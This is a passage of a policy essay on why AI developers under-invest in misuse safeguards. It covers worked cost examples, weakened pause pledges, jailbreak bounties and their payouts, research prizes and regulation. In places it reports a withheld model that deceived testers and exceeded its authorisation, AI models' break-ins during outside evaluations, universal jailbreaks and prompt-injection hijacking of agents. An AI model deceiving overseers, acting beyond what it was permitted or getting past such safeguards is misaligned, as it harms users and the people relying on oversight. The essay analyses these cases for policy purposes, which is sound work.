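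It is harder to tell how much the summer's work has improved security. Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

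Anthropic put a large effort into strengthening its own systems over the spring, but by its own account that work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. All three incidents it reported in July took place in an outside organisation's test environment.

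## Why developers build the safeguards they do

Most of the people a safeguard protects have no dealings with the company that pays for it. If a criminal uses a model to break into the hospital's server, the patients and the hospital bear most of the damage. The developer is harmed only through lawsuits, lost customers or a government order. But when a safeguard blocks the engineer, the developer may lose her business. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

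### A safeguard that doesn't pay

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million in lost usefulness and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 5%. Society would gain a net $90 million, but the developer would lose $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it leaves the safeguard out.

Now suppose that research costing $3 million would cut the usefulness cost to $4 million. The research and the improved safeguard together cost $7 million, which is still more than $5 million. The developer therefore does neither, although society would gain $93 million. If *s* is the developer's share of the harm *H*, *A* is any reward it receives, *R* is the price of the research and *C* is the usefulness cost afterwards, the research is worthwhile when

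*sH* + *A* > *R* + *C*.

The table shows how much the developer gains or loses under different incentives, in millions of dollars, compared with having no safeguard. A performance requirement sets the result and lets the developer choose the method, while a design requirement prescribes the method.

| Incentive | Existing safeguard | Research and improved safeguard | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
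| None | −5 | −2 | Neither |
| A $2.5 million reward for the research | −5 | +0.5 | Research |
| Developer bears 8% of the harm | −2 | +1 | Research |
| Performance requirement | −5 | −2 | Research |
| Design requirement that fixes the existing method | −5 | −8 | Existing safeguard |

Any reward above $2 million is enough to make the research worthwhile. That is less than the research costs, because a developer that has the improved safeguard gains $1 million by using it. Without a reward, the developer would do the research only if it had to bear more than 7% of the harm. Under a performance requirement, it must have a safeguard, so it does the research because the improved one would cost $7 million, including the research, compared with $10 million for the old one. Under the design requirement, it has no reason to do the research because it would still have to use the old method afterwards.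 Both requirements protect outsiders equally, but the design requirement leaves the usefulness cost at $10 million. The advantage of the design requirement is that an inspector can easily check that a developer has installed a particular filter, whereas misses are hard to count.

The example assumes that the developer bears the whole usefulness cost, which isn't always true. An engineer who loses an afternoon to a refusal may keep her subscription. If the developer bore only 40% of the usefulness cost, it would still adopt the existing safeguard, which would cost it $4 million and save it $5 million. But it wouldn't fund the research to improve that safeguard, which would cost $3 million and save it only $2.4 million. Outsiders would be safe, but legitimate users would face more refusals than necessary.

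### What rivals can copy

A developer also can't keep all the benefits of its research. Anthropic has published how its classifiers work, including the number of tokens over which the probe averages its scores, and a rival can use that design without repeating the experiments. In the example, a rival that copied the improved safeguard would give up $4 million of usefulness and avoid $5 million of harm, for a net gain of $1 million. The developer that did the research would lose $2 million.

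Five such developers could split the $3 million and each end up $400,000 ahead, even without a reward or a law. But any one of them would gain $1 million by letting the other four pay, so they may never agree to split it.

Copying also weakens a performance requirement. A developer that does the research pays $7 million in total. One that waits pays $4 million if a rival publishes the improvement and $10 million if no rival does, so waiting costs less on average when the chance of a rival publishing is above one half. Secrecy would prevent copying, but other developers would then have to repeat the research or go without the improvement.

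Developers can also lose customers to rivals whose models refuse less. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models this competition as a choice each developer makes between spending on safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and spending on performance, which determines how well it competes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments tend to erode because rivals can undercut a developer that spends on safety.

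Attackers can also switch models. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million of harm happens anyway, because criminals move to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The safeguard then prevents only $40 million of harm, and society's gain from the existing version falls from $90 million to $30 million. If every developer had the safeguard, criminals would have no such model to move to, and the full benefit would return.

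Improved safeguards may not make the public safer if developers respond by taking more risks. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares this to seatbelts and bicycle helmets, where added risk-taking usually reduces the safety benefit without eliminating it. It raises the concern that AI is different because companies will take more risk to beat their rivals. For example, a developer might use an improved safeguard to justify releasing a stronger model that causes $100 million of new harm. If that harm cancelled out the safeguard's benefit, the public would have a more useful model but would be no safer.

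### When developers choose safeguards efficiently

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* sets out a simple model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, often uses to reason about developers. A developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and it spends this "safety budget" on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can therefore develop better techniques, which move the safety-usefulness frontier, or try to increase the budget. In the worked example, the budget is $5 million. The existing safeguard costs more than that, but the improved one would fit if someone else had paid for the research.

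The model fits two kinds of developer. One shares the outsider's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous for a competitor a year behind to catch up. The other cares less about the risks, but people who do care have some influence over it. For example, employees it can't easily replace might threaten to quit unless it adopts certain safeguards. If the developer will give up only so much in total, these employees can choose the changes that reduce risk most within that limit.

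The model fails when a developer is trying to satisfy people whose beliefs about safety are different or poorly informed. Redwood Research gives three cases:

- If staff criticise the company without having thought much about the risks, it will adopt whatever quiets them at the lowest cost.
- Outside assessors have to convince an audience, so they concentrate on what they can justify to it, and the company improves those things.
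- A law that mandates particular measures has to name them in advance and favour ones that outsiders can verify, and companies may lobby to change them.

Suppose a filter and a long public report each cost $4 million. The filter prevents $100 million of harm and the report prevents $1 million, but the developer's critics want the report. A developer that needs to appease them will publish the report, and might do so even if the filter were cheaper. Redwood Research therefore recommends judging a proposal partly by how easily people can get a company to accept it. It also favours techniques that outsiders can test and that still work when the company applies them half-heartedly.

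A legal limit on total risk would restore the efficient choice, because each developer would look for the cheapest way to meet it. The post describes such a limit as implausible. It predicts that companies will impose roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and that governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue over the number. Many people would dispute that estimate. A narrower performance requirement, such as a minimum resistance to jailbreaks about biological weapons, doesn't depend on it.

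### The case that markets already reward better safeguards

The opposing view is that developers already have good commercial reasons to improve their safeguards. Refusals annoy customers, as Anthropic learned after it launched Fable 5. Less than three months later, it advertised 60% fewer false positives on cyber requests. In the example, a developer that has decided to keep a safeguard saves $6 million each time it spends $3 million on research, so it needs no reward.

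This incentive pushes developers to reduce only one of the two errors, false positives. A hospital can count those during a week's trial, but it can't tell how long a determined criminal would take to get past the filter. A developer can also please customers by just loosening the threshold, which takes no research, so the market rewards fewer refusals whether or not the technique has improved.

Reputation might make up for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Consumers may respond to a company's reputation too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in the following days its app rose to the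 top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

But those consumers rewarded a public stand that didn't make the app any less useful to them. Anthropic had loosened its pledge to pause development the week before, and that evidently didn't put them off. The episode also shows how rivals respond. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

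The most persuasive commercial argument for better safeguards is that they can let a developer release a model it would otherwise withhold. Suppose the model in the example would earn $50 million before any safeguard costs. It would earn $40 million with the existing safeguard, or $43 million with an improved one after paying for the research. If the alternative is not to release the model, the developer will pay for the research. However, releasing it without a safeguard would leave $45 million after the developer had borne its share of the harm. The prospect of release therefore gives the developer a commercial reason to improve its safeguards only if something prevents it from releasing the model without them, such as a law, fear of a scandal or the company's own pledge.

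### How well voluntary pledges have held

In that situation, a pledge that a company keeps works like a performance requirement it has imposed on itself. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models, securing model weights and reporting on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

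The pattern partly fits the economic argument. Every company reported what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues call "clearly incentivized by market forces". Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 17% figure is presumably right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%.

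These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protects its weights but says nothing about it scores zero, and it may have good reasons to keep quiet. Some signatories develop few models, and the study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84% on labelling AI-generated content, which is hard to explain on purely economic grounds because labelling mostly benefits outsiders. However, six of them help run the group that sets the technical standard, so sharing the development costs may have made this pledge cheaper to keep.

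Companies could make stronger promises about catastrophic risks by adopting practices their peers have already committed to. Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and such a company would have scored 75%.

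Governance rules are easy to copy. Any company can read a rival's framework and appoint an executive responsible for risk, so low scores on governance probably reflect unwillingness more than missing research. In the terms of the example, more efficient techniques would not be enough for these companies, because their safety budgets are too small even for existing measures. But the study scores written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

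Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of them had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay as needed only while it believes it has "a significant lead", as Axios quotes the policy.

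Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

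This is close to the economic argument above, but here a company is explaining its own behaviour. It doesn't show that Anthropic cares only about profit, because a developer that shared the public's concerns but was in a hurry, like the first kind in Redwood Research's model, might do the same. Anthropic (2026) also presents the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But it is easier for an outsider to check whether a company has paused than whether it believes it has a significant lead, so the new promise is harder to enforce.

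Other companies made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, some citing competitors. In December 2025, METR had counted all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. The index gave none of its nine companies an overall grade above C+.

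Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Both points are good reasons to discount the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

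The institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had by then endorsed the idea of a slowdown, on the condition that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms outsiders could verify. None offered to go first. A company mainly worried about losing ground to rivals would take this position.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training by six weeks without waiting for every rival to do the same. Its revised policy didn't require the delay if the few months that usually separate the leading American companies don't count as a "significant lead". So a company that weakens its pledge to pause is less certain to pause, but it still may. The delay also followed that summer's break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which would have made the risk to the companies harder to ignore.

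### One model released and another withheld

Fable 5 is the best example of a planned release leading a developer to put more work into safeguards. In the month before its launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. It didn't say how many people were involved.

Anthropic launched the public version with a wide safety margin and refined the classifiers over the summer. It would have earned nothing from that version while waiting for better classifiers, so the commercial incentive favoured launching with a crude safeguard and improving it later. But Anthropic had first decided not to offer the unguarded model to everyone, and a developer willing to offer it would not have needed the extra staff.

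On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

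The model's faults would have harmed customers as well as outsiders. An engineer doesn't want a coding assistant that changes files she told it to leave alone and then misreports what it did. A company that cared only about short-term sales might still have launched the model, but OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and it had other products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 line the week before and promised more soon. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice to prevent a harm that fell only on outsiders.

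### Differences in resistance to jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into it. Developers' incentives therefore matter more than they would if capability alone made models harder to jailbreak.

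The institute's own experts also looked for universal jailbreaks and found one in every system they tested, though the time they needed varied enormously. The table combines figures from the report and from a talk by institute researcher Davies (2025) in *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
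| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |

The institute doesn't say that the two systems came from the same developer, so the fortyfold difference may partly reflect a gap between companies rather than six months of progress. The comparison between recent models is better evidence that developers made different choices. Basic, widely available jailbreaks could beat some developers' models, while specialists needed many hours to beat others. Anthropic had described its first classifiers in January 2025, so developers of the less protected models had at least one published design to draw on. As with governance rules, being able to copy a safeguard didn't ensure that every developer used it.

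Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The institute doesn't name the developers in these comparisons, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer model and the companies' reputations don't suffer. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have overtaken them, so readers can't use the figures to rank today's developers.

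The difference in safeguards between biological and other requests suggests that developers respond to incentives. Blocking detailed help with dangerous pathogens loses little business, and a single failure to block it could be catastrophic. The institute observes that a category with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without hurting legitimate users.

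## Rewards: bounties, prizes, grants and purchase commitments

A reward, like the $2.5 million payment in the example of the unprofitable safeguard, can make research worthwhile when it would otherwise lose a developer money. It can also bring in people who don't work for any developer. The conditions for payment determine what they work on.

- A bounty pays for a flaw that someone has found. It draws out attacks, but it gives nobody a reason to build a better defence.
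- A prize pays for reaching a goal that the funder announced in advance. The funder doesn't need to know who can reach it, but has to define success precisely, and entrants have to finance their own attempts.
- A grant pays for proposed work. It suits early research and people without savings, though the recipient keeps the money if the idea fails.
- A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone supplies it. It rewards products that people use, so it does little for research that is years away from a product.

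### Bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI both run standing bounties for universal jailbreaks about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Accepted participants get the test questions and free use of the guarded model.

OpenAI has changed its bounty terms from model to model. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for a prompt that got answers to five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

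| Programme | What it pays for | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats | $50,000 |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks | No sum in the announcement |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, ways around account bans | $7,500 |
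| OpenAI: Security Bug Bounty | Ordinary software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses |

The last figure comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI will therefore pay more than three times as much for the worst flaw in its software as for a universal jailbreak about biological weapons. One possible reason is that engineers can usually repair a software flaw without affecting users, while blocking a jailbreak often means retraining a classifier, which may then stop more harmless requests.

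The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March excludes jailbreaks. It covers cases where text on a web page, for example, hijacks a customer's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. For other flaws that could hurt users, OpenAI considers a reward only if it could take definite steps to fix them.

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about the results of its bounties. Its first bounty, for the prototype classifiers, offered up to $15,000 and produced no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. In the public trial of February 2025, Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four who got past every question. In the campaign against the filters on Sonnet 4.5, red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.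 OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties don't include hours or results.

Pay for these hours was low, at about $15 per hour of attack in the public trial. Even if the single vulnerability in the Sonnet 4.5 campaign had earned the full $35,000, the average would have been about $20 an hour, and most participants earned nothing. Hourly pay also falls as the filter improves, because each success takes longer. When a bounty produces no jailbreaks, the filter may be strong, or the best attackers may have found better-paid work. Experts outside the programme broke one of Anthropic's filters that bounty hunters hadn't fully beaten, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

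The terms of a bounty also influence which attacks people look for. Cunningham and colleagues cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only a few questions and raised them for universal ones. They also added 5% for each further answer with at least three quarters of the detail that a model without safeguards would give. This directs effort towards the attacks Anthropic fears most, but a criminal who needs only one answer could use a narrow jailbreak, which no longer earns its finder much.

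Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which could be used to set payments. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily criminals could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. It would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. By Anthropic's account of the June suspension, the Amazon researchers' bypass would also have rated close to zero, so a bounty tied to this scale might have paid nothing for it, even though the researchers' report led to Fable 5 being taken off the market.

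Checking reports takes time too. If a company receives 300 reports and each takes an hour of an engineer's time at $100, it spends $30,000 before paying any bounties. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that curl, a widely used open-source project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many written with AI. OpenAI now adds a 15% bonus for reports that include a reproducible demonstration, which are quicker to check.

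### Why bounties seldom pay for defences

An attack is easy to verify, because the company only has to check whether the participant's prompt gets the model to answer the test questions in enough detail. A defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet, so no single demonstration proves that it works. Outsiders who want to build a defence also need things that a bounty doesn't give them, such as the classifier's training data and samples of real traffic.

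OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to paying for a defence. Its top payment of $7,500 is for reports that also recommend a fix, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. But it would not pay someone who invented a filter with half the false positives, because they would have no flaw to report.

None of these programmes pays for reports of false positives. A company could offer, say, $500 for each new kind of harmless request that its filter refuses. It already has records of most refusals, so the useful part of a report would be an expert's explanation of why the request was harmless. An attacker could also submit a borderline request, describe it as routine research and get the company to loosen the rule, so a second virologist would need to check a virologist's report.

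Bounties can make a model less useful if the company responds to each jailbreak by blocking more. Anthropic responded this way in June after the Amazon report, although no bounty had prompted that report.

Secrecy makes such programmes less useful to other companies. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This rule keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but also from other developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

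### Grants and competitions for research

Grants can pay for the defensive work that bounties leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 each for work on subjects including safeguards. The institute's Alignment Project began that July with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 its funding had grown to £27 million and it had chosen about 60 projects.

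Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, issued the largest philanthropic call. In February 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research, including jailbreaks. All three programmes cover much more than safeguards against misuse, so their totals overstate the money available for such safeguards.

It's too early to judge these grants by their results, and it will still be hard later, because funders choose teams that look likely to succeed and some of those teams would have found money elsewhere. A grant of £200,000 could pay for two or three researchers to try a new method on a small open model for a year, but it wouldn't get them access to a month of a company's traffic, which they would need to measure false positives properly.

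Direct public research has produced at least one clear result. Institute staff co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered biology out of training data, and published its methods for anyone to use.

In 2025 the SafeBench competition, run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, awarded $250,000 to eight new tests of AI safety, three of which received $50,000 each. One of those three, AgentDojo, measures both whether malicious text can hijack an agent and whether the agent still completes its ordinary tasks, so it covers safeguards and usefulness. But the competition rewarded people for measuring safeguards, and none of the money depended on anyone improving them.

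The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, paid for defences. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with AI systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. Together, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and they repaired 43 of them. The winner received $4 million, the next two teams received $3 million and $1.5 million, and the finalists agreed to release their systems as open source. These systems protect software rather than restricting what a model will do, so they aren't safeguards in the usual sense. But the competition shows that a public prize can attract serious teams when organisers can test the results automatically.

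### Evidence from vaccines and farm machinery

The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries, which couldn't pay much. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to top up the price. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea, review the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

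A supplier had to promise a number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion that matched its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. The money was paid as an extra $3.50 per dose on its first doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could earn 15% of the money, which is $225 million. That covers the extra payment on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million it would supply over the decade.

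Kremer and colleagues report that three vaccines reached the market, more than 150 million children received one, and the vaccines saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It is much harder to estimate how many of those children would have gone without a vaccine if donors had bought doses in the usual way. The first two vaccines were already in late development when the commitment began, so it can't have caused their invention. Kremer and colleagues find that coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world several years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This supports the idea that the commitment sped up supply, but the two vaccines differed in other ways.

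The strongest vaccine evidence concerns manufacturing capacity, which is where the analogy with safeguards is weakest, because supplying an existing filter to another developer takes computing power but no new factory. A purchase commitment would mainly help an independent company that wants to sell filters but fears that the large developers won't buy them. For example, a group of hospitals could promise to pay extra for models whose filters meet a published standard, though they would first need a way to test whether the filters meet it.

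*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held for new farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. It compares the prizes offered each year with the number of entries and with patents for the same kinds of machine. Prizes attracted many more entries and were followed by better patents. Medals had more effect than money, probably because a medal helped a manufacturer sell its machines.

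A society might offer prizes in areas that already interest inventors, in which case the patents would have come anyway. Brunt and colleagues could partly rule this out because for some years the society chose its prize categories by a fixed rotation, regardless of inventors' interest. They found that the effect of prizes on patents was especially clear under the rotation, and they found no sign that inventors had merely switched from other work.

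That is stronger evidence than exists for most prizes, though it comes from machines that judges could test in a field. A plough that does well in one field will probably do well in the next, but attackers will study a winning filter and change their methods. The finding about medals may carry over better. Companies would compete for the reputation that came with a public award for the developers whose systems hold out longest against the UK AI Security Institute's experts.

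### A prize for halving false positives

Suppose a government offers a prize for a filter that blocks half as many harmless requests as an existing one while missing no more harmful ones. The organisers need a reference filter to compare entries against and a model for all the filters to guard. If that model has open weights, anyone can enter a probe that reads its internal activity, but a filter that works well on an open model may do worse on a closed frontier model. Developers could help by testing the finalists on their own models.

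Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers at a fixed refusal rate by counting the attacks that got through. For the prize, organisers would instead adjust each entry's threshold until it missed, say, 5% of a set of attacks, then lock the threshold and count how many harmless requests the entry blocked.

The test needs many harmless requests, and they must be new to the entrants, who could otherwise train on them. If the reference filter stops 0.05% of harmless requests, it will stop about five in a sample of 10,000. An entry that is no better has about a 12% chance of stopping two or fewer and appearing to have halved the rate. With 20 such entries, there is a 93% chance that at least one wins by luck. In a sample of 100,000, the reference filter would stop about 50, and an equally good entry would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping 25 or fewer. An entry that had exactly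 halved the rate would still fail nearly half the time, so entrants would need to aim for a somewhat lower rate.

A filter could reach that target by improving only on ordinary traffic. The organisers should therefore add separate samples from virologists, security engineers and speakers of several languages, and require that none of these groups gets more false positives than before.

Holding the miss rate steady is harder, because it depends on who is attacking. A filter trained on last year's jailbreaks may stop 95% of them and fail against next year's. In a second round, paid red-teamers should spend the same number of hours attacking the reference filter and each of the best entries, without knowing which is which, and change their methods as they learn. Their pay should rise with each success, to discourage them from favoring a friend's entry.

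Universal jailbreaks are too rare to decide such a contest, because a difference between one and two would mean almost nothing. Detailed answers to harmful questions are more common, so the organisers could count those instead and disqualify any entry with a universal jailbreak.

Someone also has to judge those answers. In Anthropic's public trial, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of results. That error is small for research but could deny someone a prize, so contestants should be able to appeal to a human expert.

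Without a limit on computing, the easiest way to win would be to run a very large model on every request. The organisers could require that an entry use no more computation and add no more delay than the reference filter, measured on the same machines. They should also limit how often each team can submit, because a team that saw its score every day could learn the hidden test by trial and error.

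The hardest choice is how much the winner has to publish. If the design stays secret, other developers can't copy it, and the public has paid to improve one company's product. If the winner publishes everything, attackers can test their jailbreaks on a private copy until one works. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the architecture and training method, as Anthropic has largely done for its classifiers, and to share the trained filter and its training data only with developers that agree to protect them. The attacks would stay secret. The organisers could let the second-round attackers read whatever the winner will publish, so that the test reflects what real attackers would be able to read.

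The prize also has to be large enough to make up for the risk of losing. In the earlier example, a developer needed a reward of at least $2 million to make the research worthwhile. If it thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize has to be at least $8 million. A university team might enter for less, especially with a grant to cover its early work. Organisers could hold back part of the money until a developer has used the filter for six months, because the filter can help the engineer and the virologist only if developers adopt it.

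### Market access as a reward

Some companies would value an earlier release more than cash. The United States already uses this kind of reward in medicine. Since 2007, a company that gets approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases has received a voucher for faster review of another drug. It can sell the voucher, and some have sold for more than $100 million. But Novartis earned the first one for a malaria drug it had sold abroad for years, so the voucher can't have caused that drug's invention.

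There is no well-known equivalent for AI safeguards. A government's offer of faster approval has little value unless developers must wait for approval before releasing their models. The nearest case is Fable 5's return in July with a stricter classifier. Being able to sell the model again was probably worth far more to Anthropic than any bounty or prize described here. But this settled only one dispute. Anthropic complained afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, so other developers couldn't know what they would have to achieve to get the same treatment.

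Companies sometimes set themselves a similar condition. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for one.

A government that offered access as a reward could end up with overly strict safeguards, because the public is more likely to blame officials for an attack than for delays to a virologist's work. To reward better techniques rather than stricter settings, the government would have to set limits on both the harmful requests a safeguard misses and the legitimate ones it blocks, and test for both before granting the faster release.

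## Requirements: laws, government orders and liability

A developer can't ignore a law as it could a prize. A performance requirement might set how long a model has to withstand expert attackers, while a design requirement might prescribe a particular filter. Under a disclosure requirement, the developer must publish its plans or report what went wrong, but it can decide how much protection to provide. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides whether the developer has to pay for it.

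A requirement can also be technology-forcing, which Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define as a standard that firms can't meet with existing technology. If the best filter on the market already meets a standard, the standard may only make other developers copy that filter. That would still help, since several developers haven't copied designs that Anthropic published, but it wouldn't improve the best available trade-off between safeguards and usefulness.

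### What the current rules demand

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Performance, but with no number attached |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Follow a described process for meeting the Act, or show compliance another way | Mostly process, optional |
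| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Disclosure |
| US export-control order of 12 June 2026 | Keep foreign nationals from using two models | Limit on access |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to addressing the loss of usefulness from safeguards. Companies that sign it recognise that advancing the state of the art includes developing methods that target a specific risk and keep beneficial abilities, such as reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". According to the Code, such precision takes more technical effort than a blunter method. The virologist would want this precision from a rule, but the companies only recognise it as an aim, and the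 passage doesn't limit how many of her questions a filter may block.

Under the same passage, a developer may reach equal or better safety by other means. Signing the Code is also optional, and a developer may show that it complies with the Act by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe.

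On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. By December it had held those powers for only four months, which is too short to show how strictly it will use them.

Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This makes a voluntary pledge enforceable while it lasts. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from loosening its pledge to pause.

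The US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle software vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised to take part in it, to give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks. It also offered to help develop a shared industry standard, which it described as voluntary. However, it wants the government to make the eventual rules legally binding.

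### A sudden order

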